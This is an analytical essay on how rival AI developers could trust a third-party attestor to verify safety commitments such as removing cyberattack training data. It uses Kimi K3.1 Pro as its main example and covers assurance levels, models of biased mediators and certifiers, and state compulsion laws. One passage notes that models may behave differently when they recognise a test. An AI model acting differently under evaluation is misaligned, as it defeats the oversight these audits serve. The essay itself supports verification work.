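# Who rival AI developers could accept as a neutral attestor of safety compliance

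## What an attestor does and why rival developers might need one

An attestor is an outside body that examines an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's non-public evidence and tells others whether the developer kept a stated commitment. Auditors of company accounts and arms treaty inspectors do similar work. AI developers now make promises that outsiders cannot see them keep, such as leaving certain material out of a model's training. Outside checking is also becoming routine. Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors.

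Suppose two developers each promise to keep material about cyberattacks out of the training of their next model. A model that has learned less about breaking software is probably worse at some of the security work that customers pay for. Each developer might accept that disadvantage if the other does too, but each has a reason to drop the promise quietly if it suspects the other of doing so. Inspecting the rival's training data, logs and internal messages would settle the matter, but those are what the two companies compete with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced developers, describes the same pressure across the industry, where careful companies pay for safety work while careless ones make similar claims and spend less.

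Rival developers do not open their files to each other, though each might open them to a third party. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, defines verification roughly as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and says this should be done without exposing proprietary information or weakening the system's security. The brief also notes that a third party everyone trusts can be hard to find.

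### From a promise to a believed report

Attestation takes five steps. The developer makes a compliance claim, which is a specific, checkable statement that it kept a promise to do or not do something. It gives the attestor access to evidence. The attestor examines that evidence, and a good one also asks for evidence the developer did not think to offer. The attestor then reports its findings, usually without revealing the developer's secrets. Finally, the rival decides whether to believe the report.

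That decision is hard because the rival cannot see the evidence either. It can only judge whether the attestor was competent, saw enough, and had any motive to slant the result. A neutral attestor has no stake in which developer or country a report helps. Both sides must also believe this, because a report from an attestor the rival suspects is of no use to the rival, even if the attestor is honest.

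Much of what outside bodies now do with AI models is evaluation rather than verification. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring or describing the properties of a model or a company, and "verification" for confirming whether a particular claim is true. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an evaluation in which two government AI safety institutes, one British and one American, tested how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could attack software. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the institutes did not name. Such a result shows what the model could do on the day of the test. Checking whether its developer had promised anything, and kept to it, requires evidence from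 the company's records.

### What outsiders can check about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released that model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and test them without the developer's consent. Nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. The company's announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the full weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed cyberattack-related material from training so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do.

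Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the removal in more detail. Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the rise to security-related text in mid-training (a stage between the initial bulk training and the final tuning) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

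It then measured the effect on an in-house test. The model receives a program's source code, such as the Linux kernel's, along with the compiled program and a short hint, and has to find a way to run any code it chooses on the target. A version that Moonshot trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%. These are separate builds, so the figures do not show one model losing a skill. Kimi K3, the older model, had scored 33.3% on the same test, as Constantin notes, so the new model was far better at writing exploits even after the removal.

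Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can measure how well the released model attacks software. They cannot rerun Moonshot's own test unless the company shares the tasks, but they can use another, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, and their requests don't pass through a company filter. They cannot check the 9.5-point gap, because it depends on a build that Moonshot did not share.

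Outsiders can't inspect the training data either, and a test score can't show how much of it was removed. A model could score 81% whether its developer removed half the security data or removed all of it and found that hacking skill came with general coding skill anyway. For Kimi K3, Moonshot published the weights, the training infrastructure and the method of collecting the datasets, but not the datasets themselves, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. To check the claim about K3.1 Pro, somebody would need inside access to the data before and after the removal, the rule that decided what to remove, and the logs that tie the cleaned data to the training run behind the published weights.

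Even then, the attestor would first have to establish exactly what the claim covers. Security-related data is a loose category, and a textbook chapter on memory errors might or might not belong in it. The attestor would also have to settle which stages of training count. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, and the removal Maier describes covers mid-training and reinforcement learning. If Kimi K3's initial bulk training included cyberattack material, K3.1 Pro inherited what Kimi K3 learned from it, and Moonshot's claim could still be true.

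### The same claim about a closed model

Anthropic, an American developer, has made a comparable claim about a model that outsiders cannot download. According to the trade publication ITPro, the company wrote that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic also described the model's cyber abilities as less advanced than those of Mythos, a stronger model it had initially released only to selected institutions.

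Outsiders can check neither statement without Anthropic's help. A customer can send requests to Opus 4.7, but Anthropic runs safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk ones. When an attempt at an exploit fails, the customer cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguards blocked it. The training is as hidden from outsiders as Moonshot's. The wording is also looser. A company can truthfully say it experimented with efforts to reduce something even if it reduced it very little, so an attestor would need a more definite claim before it could verify anything.

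Claims like these also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Two months later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which its *System Card* (2026) reported as matching or exceeding the newer Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the document. Nothing in this suggests bad faith, but a rival that had relied in July on Opus models staying weaker than Mythos models would have been wrong by the end of September. An attestor's report on a single model would not have warned it.

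### Four levels of assurance

How much an attestor can conclude depends on how much access it has to the developer. Brundage and colleagues sort audits of developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence each audit can give. They designed the levels for closed models and say that only part of the scheme applies to open-weight ones, though claims about training data raise much the same problem for both.

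| Level | Time and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents, the company's written statements about training | Three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system reliably assists novel cyberattacks | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
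| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, subsets of the training data, staff interviews | The company's internal test results hold up, and it followed its own release rule for this model | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; anything outside the samples |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and computing records, with authority to examine any area | No hidden training run above an agreed size exists | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chip supply; collusion among several parties |
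| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An auditor could check Moonshot's claim more thoroughly at each level. At AAL-1 it would mostly rely on the company's written statements about its training. At AAL-2 it could read samples of the cleaned data, compare them with the logs and repeat the in-house test, perhaps on both builds. That would probably catch a careless removal that missed a whole source of hacking tutorials, but not a company that showed the auditor one dataset and trained on another. At AAL-3 the auditor would have all the training data and cryptographic records tying it to the run, which would make such a swap hard to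 hide. An AAL-4 auditor would also distrust the machines that produced those records.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of that year, given some investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They called AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and AAL-4, the highest level, "infeasible", but thought the two might be possible by early and late 2027 respectively if substantial funding arrived soon. One obstacle is that it is technically hard to keep a record of a company's chip use complete enough that a large secret training run would leave a gap, a practice called compute accounting. Methods for working securely with a company's secrets are also immature. One system that lets an evaluator and a developer run a test without showing each other their inputs had worked only on small models outside commercial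 use.

AAL-4 adds logging software with mathematical proofs of correctness, chips that attest to what they are running, and laboratories that take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed on whether such hardware checks could work between rival states. The most optimistic suggested it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the least optimistic thought it was impossible.

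The missing levels matter more to a rival than to most readers of an audit. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. A customer or an insurer can often accept that assumption, but a competitor that suspects cheating wants to know whether it is true. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

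### American rivals, and rivals across the Pacific

A developer's scepticism depends a good deal on who the rival is. American developers distrust one another, but they share a legal system. A company that misled a competitor by lying to an attestor could face action in the courts or by federal agencies, and its employees could give evidence. The competitor therefore does not have to rely on the attestor's report alone. An AAL-2 audit backed by the threat of legal consequences might well be enough for some promises between, say, Anthropic and OpenAI.

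An American developer and a Chinese one have no such common backstop, and each side has a different reason for suspicion. Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that the Chinese side cannot separate an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models from the interests of those companies. Dong also argues that an open safety pledge does little to reassure Washington if no outsider has verified it. Three months before the Kimi K3.1 Pro release, for example, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reports. Officials who believe the accusation are unlikely to accept the company's word on a dataset.

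An attestor's national allegiance, meaning the ties of law, staff, funding and location that bind it to one state, therefore matters much more in the Chinese-American case. Brundage and colleagues think this case may ultimately require AAL-4, the strictest standard, which nobody can yet meet there. Dong proposes starting anyway, arguing that Cold War arms control did not wait for trust and that scientists from both countries could design the checks together while trust is still scarce. Dong acknowledges that AI is hard to inspect, since models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

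An assurance level fixes how deep an audit goes and leaves open who conducts it. The candidates are these:

- government AI safety institutes
- nonprofit evaluators
- accounting and consulting firms
- bodies that the AI industry funds itself
- international organizations
- bodies in neutral countries
- joint inspection teams from both sides
- chips that report on themselves

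## What theory says about believing an attestor that may be partial

For all eight candidates, a rival would doubt whether a clean report meant anything. The usual answer is that the attestor must be neutral, but neutrality combines several properties, and an attestor can have some without the others. It can depend on the developer it examines, most obviously for its fees, or on that developer's rivals, perhaps because its staff hope to work for one of them. It can also depend on a state. The American institute that tested Kimi K3 sells no product that competes with Moonshot's, but it belongs to the government that has accused Moonshot of using banned chips. An attestor with none of these ties may still lack the competence to detect a breach.

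An attestor that depends on the developer it examines will tend to clear violators, while one that depends on a rival will tend to condemn developers that complied. An attestor with a national allegiance can err in either direction, depending on which country the developer is from. An incompetent attestor makes both kinds of mistake unintentionally.

### What a clean report is worth

An honest attestor gives a baseline for measuring how much suspicion weakens a clean report. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its rival is keeping a promise at 0.70, and an honest attestor clears 95% of compliant developers and, by mistake, 20% of violators. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 700 would comply and 665 of those would receive a clean report, as would 60 of the 300 violators. Compliant developers would therefore receive 665 of the 725 clean reports, so a clean report raises the developer's estimate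 from 0.70 to about 0.92.

Now add a chance, c, that the examined side controls the attestor, and assume that a controlled attestor clears everyone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

belief after a clean report = 0.70 × [c + 0.95(1 − c)] ÷ {0.70 × [c + 0.95(1 − c)] + 0.30 × [c + 0.20(1 − c)]}

| Chance that the examined side controls the attestor (c) | Share of violators that get a clean report | Belief after a clean report | Belief after a failing report |
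|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.70 | No failing report ever appears |

At c = 1 the reader learns nothing, so its belief stays at 0.70. The last column barely changes because a controlled attestor never fails anybody, so any failing report must have come from an honest one. A rival can therefore believe a failing report even from an attestor whose passing reports it discounts.

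Because c is the reader's opinion of the attestor, two readers of the same report can give it different values. Suppose an American institute clears an American developer. An American competitor might put c at 0.1 and a Chinese developer might put it at 0.5. If both started at 0.70, the American competitor moves to 0.89 and the Chinese developer to 0.79, even if the institute was honest.

If the same institute fails a Chinese developer, the suspicion is that it is biased against the developer rather than in its favor. A reader in Beijing who sees an even chance that the institute would fail every Chinese company would lower their belief that the developer complied only from 0.70 to 0.58, while a reader who trusts the institute would lower it to 0.13.

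An attestor's competence matters about as much as who controls it. A clean report from an honest attestor that misses 60% of violations leaves the reader about 79% confident that the developer complied. That is no better than a clean report from a capable attestor that the developer has a 50% chance of controlling. Replacing a skilled attestor of doubtful independence with an independent but less skilled one may therefore gain nothing.

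### Why a partial mediator may be easier to believe

Research on mediators in wars gives some reason to doubt that it is enough for every reader to think an attestor incorruptible. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) models a mediator who tells one side of a dispute how likely the other is to fight. She has some private information but cannot prove it. If she warns that the opponent will fight, the side she is advising offers more, and war becomes less likely whether or not the warning is true. A mediator who cares only about peace therefore has a reason to give that warning every time, so the side she is advising has no reason to believe her.

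With Kydd's illustrative values, the mediator has a strong temptation to lie. Suppose she has learned that the opponent is probably unwilling to fight. If she says so, the side she is advising makes a smaller offer, and the chance of war is 20%. If she lies, the chance is about 3%. Assuming that war harms her as much as it harms that side, she prefers to tell the truth only if she cares about the terms of the settlement at least 78% as much as that side does, which means she must be biased in its favour.

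Kydd illustrates the argument with two warnings. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and the Argentines did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks in which the Russians warned of a NATO ground invasion, and Serbia accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, but notes a rival account in which the invasion threat mattered little.

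*The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) models a role closer to an attestor's than advising a side to make concessions. Two players must each decide whether to cooperate, and each fears that the other will exploit its cooperation. Some players would cooperate if they expected the same in return, while others would cheat regardless. A mediator knows something about which kind each player is and tells the other in private. If "cooperate" means "keep the promise", this is very nearly the problem of two developers who have both promised to leave cyberattack material out of training.

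If the game is played only once, a mediator who just wants cooperation vouches for everybody, so neither player learns anything. A mediator who favours one player can be honest with that player about the other. She can't be honest with the other player about her favourite, because she would be happy to see the other player exploited. Only a mediator who would rather see the deal collapse than either side cheated can be honest with both. Kydd calls such a mediator exploitation averse.

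For attestors, having no stake in which side a report helps is therefore necessary but not sufficient. An international inspectorate whose budget depends on an agreement surviving has a reason to overlook breaches, even if it favours neither country. In the worked example, such an inspectorate would raise c even though nobody has captured it. Scholars who defend neutral mediators sometimes define "neutral" differently. As Kydd points out, the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus finds neutral mediators credible, but defines neutral as preferring an outcome between the two offers on the table, so his neutral mediator does care about the result.

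### How far this carries over to attestors

Kydd's mediators deal in what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker can make freely and nobody can check. An attestor can also publish part of its evidence and accept legal liability for false statements, each of which makes its motives less important. But the more evidence an attestor must withhold to protect a developer's secrets, the more the rival has to rely on the attestor's word, and the more strongly Kydd's results apply.

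An attestor's credibility also depends on where its information comes from. Kydd argues that a mediator who only relays what each side tells her solves nothing, because a side that would bluff its opponent would also bluff her. An AAL-1 audit is in a similar position because it relies mostly on the company's own statements.

The ties that give an attestor better information can also make it less credible. Haig could judge British resolve because of his long association with British officials, but the same association made him useless to Argentina. An AI attestor staffed by a developer's former engineers would know which logs to ask for and which datasets were likely to be missing, but a rival might reasonably wonder whether those engineers were still loyal to the developer or still owned shares in it.

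Reputation is the part of the theory that applies least well to AI attestors. In a repeated version of Kydd's game, clients never again hire a mediator who vouches for a player that then cheats. The prospect of losing future work can keep a mildly biased mediator honest, but only if the cheating is discovered. Kydd thinks this model fits the judges at medieval trade fairs, who vouched for merchants over many years, better than a president brokering one historic peace agreement.

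An attestor has less to lose by lying when false clearances rarely surface. As a simplified example, suppose it would lose all future work if caught, and values each future audit at 90% of the one before, so that its future work is worth nine audits today. If half of all false clearances eventually surface, a lie costs it 4.5 audits' income on average. If one in twenty surfaces, the cost is less than half an audit's income, which a modest bribe would cover. A whistleblower or a leak might expose a breach of a promise about training data, but the released model need not show any sign of it, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

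### One attestor from each side

If each side believes only its own people, they could use an attestor from each side. Under this two-attestor rule, an American and a Chinese attestor examine the same developer, which passes only if both clear it. Suppose the developer is Chinese and the reader American. At worst, the Chinese attestor clears everyone, so its approval adds nothing. But the American attestor must also agree, and if the reader trusts that attestor, the reader's belief that the developer complies is about 0.92 after both clear it. The reader doesn't need to trust the Chinese attestor. The same is true for a Chinese reader and an American developer.

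This applies Kydd's one-sided honesty. The attestor that favours the reader doesn't want the reader to be cheated, so the reader can believe it when it clears a rival. If both attestors are honest and their mistakes are independent, a joint clearance raises the reader's belief that the rival is complying to about 0.98. But that independence is doubtful, because a developer could fool both teams by showing them the same doctored dataset. The reader's belief would then be back at 0.92 at best.

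The rule gives each side a veto, so an attestor that wants to free its own country's developers from a promise can refuse to clear the rival. Even two honest attestors would refuse to clear nearly 10% of compliant developers, compared with 5% for one, so the examined side could not easily tell a political refusal from a mistaken one. If the two attestors published separate findings, outsiders would at least know which one had refused.

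The two-attestor rule also requires each side to admit the other's people, which developers wanted an attestor to avoid. Although the attestor would come from the rival's country rather than from the rival itself, a Chinese developer may see little difference between an American company and an inspector with close ties to the American government. The rule therefore suits claims that an inspector can check without seeing much else. Checking how many chips a building contains probably reveals less unrelated information than checking a promise about one category of training data.

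### When the developer is the customer

The examples so far took the attestor's standards as fixed, but an attestor that sells its services also decides how strict to be and how much to reveal. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still collect a large share of the value at stake.

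Celik and Strausz (2026) give a simple version of the result in *Informative Certification*. Each seller knows the probability that its product is good, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across sellers. A seller can earn the square of the probability that buyers assign to its product, so a product that buyers give a 0.5 chance of being good earns 0.25. The certifier sells certificates to anyone for 0.25, without testing anything. Buyers assume that only the worst seller would go without one, so they offer nothing for an uncertified product. Every other seller therefore buys a certificate. Certified products earn 0.25, all of which goes to the certifier, and buyers learn almost nothing.

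Something similar could happen to AI developers if customers and regulators treated a missing certificate as an admission of guilt. This would be most likely where the developer chooses and pays its own examiner. Stahl and Strausz (2017) observe that when the seller buys certification, its absence suggests the seller has something to hide, whereas a buyer who decides not to order a check learns nothing from that decision. But an AI developer can have innocent reasons to refuse an attestor, such as trade secrets or its government's rules on foreign access. A missing certificate is then weaker evidence against the developer than it would be in Lizzeri's market, and an empty certificate would be harder to sell.

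Lizzeri's model also assumes that sellers know their own quality, which is only partly true of developers. A developer knows whether it broke a promise on purpose, but it may not know whether some hacking tutorials slipped through its filter. Celik and Strausz study sellers with this kind of partial knowledge and find that a monopoly certifier gets them to reveal everything they know but supplies too little new evidence. This is because more informative tests for weak sellers would tempt stronger sellers to pose as weak, and the certifier would have to leave the stronger sellers more money to prevent it. An attestor that worked this way would be poor at finding breaches that the developer itself had missed.

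A flat fee, the same whatever the attestor finds, seems a sensible safeguard against the sale of favourable verdicts. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) finds that a profit-maximising certifier responds to a flat fee by grouping weaker sellers with stronger ones under the same certificates, so that all of them are willing to pay. The paper leaves aside the possibility that the certifier misreports what it found, which is the risk flat fees are meant to reduce. For rivals worried about a corrupt attestor, reducing that risk may be worth some loss of detail.

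A coarse report, such as a pass or fail, can still be useful. In the worked example, a pass alone raised belief from 0.70 to 0.92. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, note that product testers who issue pass-or-fail labels typically keep the exact results confidential. Developers with secrets to protect would want the same.

Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, show that a less precise certificate can inform a market better if more sellers seek it as a result. They note that only about half of American municipal bonds carry a detailed credit rating, while the simpler Energy Star label covers 96% of dishwashers sold in the US. Rivals might similarly learn more from a moderately deep audit that every developer accepts than from a very deep one that most refuse.

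Who sets the pass mark matters more. In Lizzeri's model the certifier sets its own, but rival developers could write the test and the standard into their agreement and leave the attestor to apply them. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn. But competition would also let developers choose their attestor, and they might not choose the strictest.

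### Choosing a lenient attestor

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) examines how the owner of an idea, such as a proposed technical standard, chooses a certifier to persuade users to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give the owner's interests. A certifier that gives them less weight is more likely to refuse, but its endorsement is more persuasive. The owner usually does best by choosing the most lenient certifier that users will still believe, so weaker proposals go to tougher certifiers.

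Suppose, as before, that a rival will keep its own promise if it puts the probability that the other side is complying at 0.75 or higher. If that belief starts at 0.70, the examined developer can choose an attestor that clears every compliant company and 78% of violators, and a clean report will still just raise the belief to 0.75. If it starts at 0.50, the attestor can clear only a third of violators. This is mildly encouraging for agreements between American and Chinese developers, where suspicion is high and only a tough attestor would persuade anybody, but less so for a company that its peers already trust.

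Lerner and Tirole's result requires users to know how lenient each certifier is and owners to have many certifiers to choose from. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) provides some evidence for it in a field where both conditions are plausible. The paper compared nearly 60 standard-setting organizations and found that those friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, such as promises to license patents freely. The pattern was weaker where an owner had few organizations to choose from. Few organizations can audit a leading AI developer, and they have short records, so a rival would find it hard to judge how strict each one is. A developer would also tend to pick an auditor just strict enough for its customers and insurers, who are easier to satisfy than a suspicious rival.

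Shopping around for an attestor does more harm when failed attempts stay hidden. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, explain that certifiers often conceal unsuccessful applications because applicants want to avoid the stigma of rejection. Credit rating agencies, for example, have accepted a "break-up fee" from a company that disliked its proposed rating and then left the rating unpublished. In the worked example, a violator that can secretly try two honest attestors, whose mistakes are independent, has a 36% chance of getting a clean report. With three attestors, the chance is 49%. A reader who knows this should put the probability that a developer with a clean report complied at only about 0.87 with two attestors and 0.83 with three, even though every attestor was honest. Rivals could prevent this by agreeing that each developer must name its attestor before an examination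 begins and that the attestor must report the result either way.

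## What states can legally force an attestor to do

Rival developers can agree that an attestor must report its result whether or not it is favorable, but a state with power over the attestor can override that agreement. Compulsion laws let a state order an organization to hand over information, assist the state, or keep an order secret. These laws, together with rules on exporting data and technology, can undermine an attestation in three ways. A state can make the attestor disclose what it saw, which exposes the examined developer's secrets even if the report is accurate. It can make the attestor stay silent or alter its work, which misleads the rival who relies on the report. It can also forbid the developer to cooperate, in which case nobody gets a report.

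### American orders to disclose

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, without a separate court order for each target. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and officials then send companies written directives. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

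Only an "electronic communication service provider" can receive a directive, but under the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* the term covers phone companies, email services and cloud hosts. In 2024 Congress added "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to carry or store communications. The new clause exempts only organizations that serve primarily as hotels or similar lodgings, homes, community facilities or restaurants. Even without that clause, American courts have read the term to include any company that gives its staff corporate email, according to a chapter published by the law firm Alston & Bird. An evaluator that keeps a developer's messages on its server could plausibly qualify. The Justice Department told the Senate in 2024 that it would use the new clause only for the kind of company at issue in one dispute before the surveillance court,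 but the statute contains no such limit.

Section 702 forbids agencies to target Americans intentionally, so the evaluator would receive the order without being its target. But an engineer at Moonshot in Beijing is a foreigner abroad, so an agency could target the engineer's email address and require the evaluator to hand over whatever the engineer had sent. The agency would need a foreign intelligence purpose. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a legal briefing, lists the categories the court had authorized: counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. A private AI company doesn't obviously belong in any of them, though officials could argue that its dealings with the Chinese government do.

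The recipient of a directive must immediately provide all the information, facilities or assistance that the collection requires, while keeping the collection secret. The U.S. Code's *§ 1881a. Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* also lets the recipient contest the directive by petitioning the surveillance court. A judge has five days for an initial review and 30 for a full review, and may set the directive aside only if it violates the statute or another law. Anyone who disobeys the court's order may be punished for contempt. The petition stays under seal, and if the government asks, the judge reads the government's submissions without showing them to the recipient. The right to petition belongs to the company that received the directive, so Moonshot would have to rely on the evaluator to contest it, and would probably never learn that the directive existed.

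Congress extended Section 702, the authority behind these directives, for six weeks on 30 April 2026, after a 261–111 House vote reported in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). The House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and Section 702 lapsed the next day. Existing directives remain in force until they expire, and the court can still punish a company that disobeys them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center, a policy institute, recounts that Yahoo refused to comply with a directive during a similar gap in 2008 and lost. It expects the authority for existing directives to run until March 2027.

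By November, supporters of renewal hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner were among those pressing for a vote before the newly elected Congress arrives (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Critics mainly want officials to get a warrant before they search the collected messages for Americans' communications, which would not help a Chinese developer. One bill that the Congressional Research Service describes would also narrow the definition of a provider, which would help evaluators more. If Congress does nothing, the government will eventually need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

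National security letters are narrower, and the FBI can issue them without a judge's prior approval. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* compares them to administrative subpoenas and lists five statutes that allow them, all aimed at customer records. With a letter to an evaluator's email company, the FBI could identify the person behind an account but not learn what that person wrote. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the FBI can add a gag if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or somebody's safety. The U.S. Code's *18 USC 3511* lets the recipient ask a court to review both the letter and the gag, though here too the judge can consider government evidence in private. According to the U.S. Code, companies under a gag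 can publish how many letters they have received only in bands such as 0–999, so the public could not tell whether an attestor in that band had received one letter or 900.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, communications and cloud companies must produce customer data they control, even if they store it abroad (*18 U.S.C. § 2713. Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*). Investigators still need the proper legal process, which for the contents of recent stored messages is a warrant (*18 U.S.C. § 2703. Required disclosure of customer communications or records*). An evaluator that keeps files on its own machines is probably outside this rule for cloud companies, because the definition reproduced in *18 U.S.C. § 2713* is limited to services offered to the public. But most evaluators rent storage, and the company they rent it from is covered. An evaluator that moved Moonshot's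 files to an American cloud company's server in Singapore would therefore gain very little protection. A grand jury can also subpoena the evaluator directly, as it can any other American organization.

### Chinese duties to assist

Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Under Article 14, as summarized by China Justice Observer, a legal information site, an agency doing intelligence work lawfully may require any relevant organization or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation". Military and civilian intelligence have separate chains of command, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's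 future intelligence competitions*, so an attestor might receive demands from either.

Under Article 28, obstructing intelligence work can lead to 15 days' detention, or to criminal charges in serious cases. Article 27 lets organizations report officials who exceed their powers. The law has no court procedure for contesting a request, and no equivalent of the deadlines and written reasons required under American law.

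Scholars disagree about how much Article 7 compels. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) described it as part of a shift from defending China against foreign spies to obliging citizens and companies to help China's own spies. *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (Daum, 2024) argues that readers have made too much of the article, because it states a general principle and is limited by both the words "in accordance with the law" and a separate clause protecting people's rights. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun had already made a similar argument on behalf of Huawei in a declaration to American regulators. *The Zhong Lun Declaration on the Obligations of Huawei* (Clarke, 2019) replied that legal limits mean little if no court will enforce them against the party-state.

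Daum is probably right about the text, but that does little to reassure a foreign rival. Daum concedes in the title that the statute is a poor guide to what officials can obtain, and Clarke's point about the courts would hold even if Article 7 did not exist. An American developer worried about a Chinese attestor would therefore need some reason to think that the attestor could refuse a request and survive, and neither a legal opinion on what "support" means nor an amendment to the article would do much to provide one.

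### Orders to stay silent or change the work

Britain has an unusually explicit power to make an organization change how its systems work. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with a senior judge's approval, serve a telecommunications operator with a technical capability notice. The notice obliges the operator to build or keep the ability to carry out future surveillance warrants, which can mean removing encryption that the operator itself applied. The operator may not reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission. It can ask the minister to review the notice and can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. Since a 2024 amendment, it may not reduce the government's existing access during a review.

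The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had served such a notice on Apple the month before, demanding access to the encrypted backups of users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers rather than provide that access, and took the case to the tribunal. In April the tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep even the bare details of the case secret. The American director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order, limited to British users.

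A small evaluator is a much less likely target than Apple. Still, the act's definition of an operator includes anyone who controls a communications system in Britain, and a secure channel for receiving a developer's files is arguably such a system. A notice could require the evaluator to keep the ability to decrypt files that it had told the developer it could not read. The evaluator would then have to continue giving a false assurance or withdraw it without explanation.

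Neither that power nor the American ones let officials dictate an attestor's findings, and the First Amendment would make it hard for the American government to force a private body to publish something it knows to be false. But a gag order could still make a true report misleading, for example if an evaluator reported that a developer kept its promise but couldn't add that an intelligence agency now has the developer's files. Articles 7 and 14 are less specific about what assistance may involve, and a Chinese official who wanted an evaluator to leave out a finding could call the omission necessary cooperation. Any of these governments could also apply pressure without an order, for instance by delaying a visa or cancelling a contract.

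### Laws that forbid a developer to cooperate

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Violations with serious consequences can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000). A long dispute between Chinese and American regulators over audit papers raised a similar problem. Article 36 doesn't literally cover a private evaluator, or a foreign institute that tests AI but has no police or judicial role. But a cautious company lawyer might think that data given to an American evaluator would probably reach American prosecutors, and ask for approval anyway, for which Article 36 sets no deadline.

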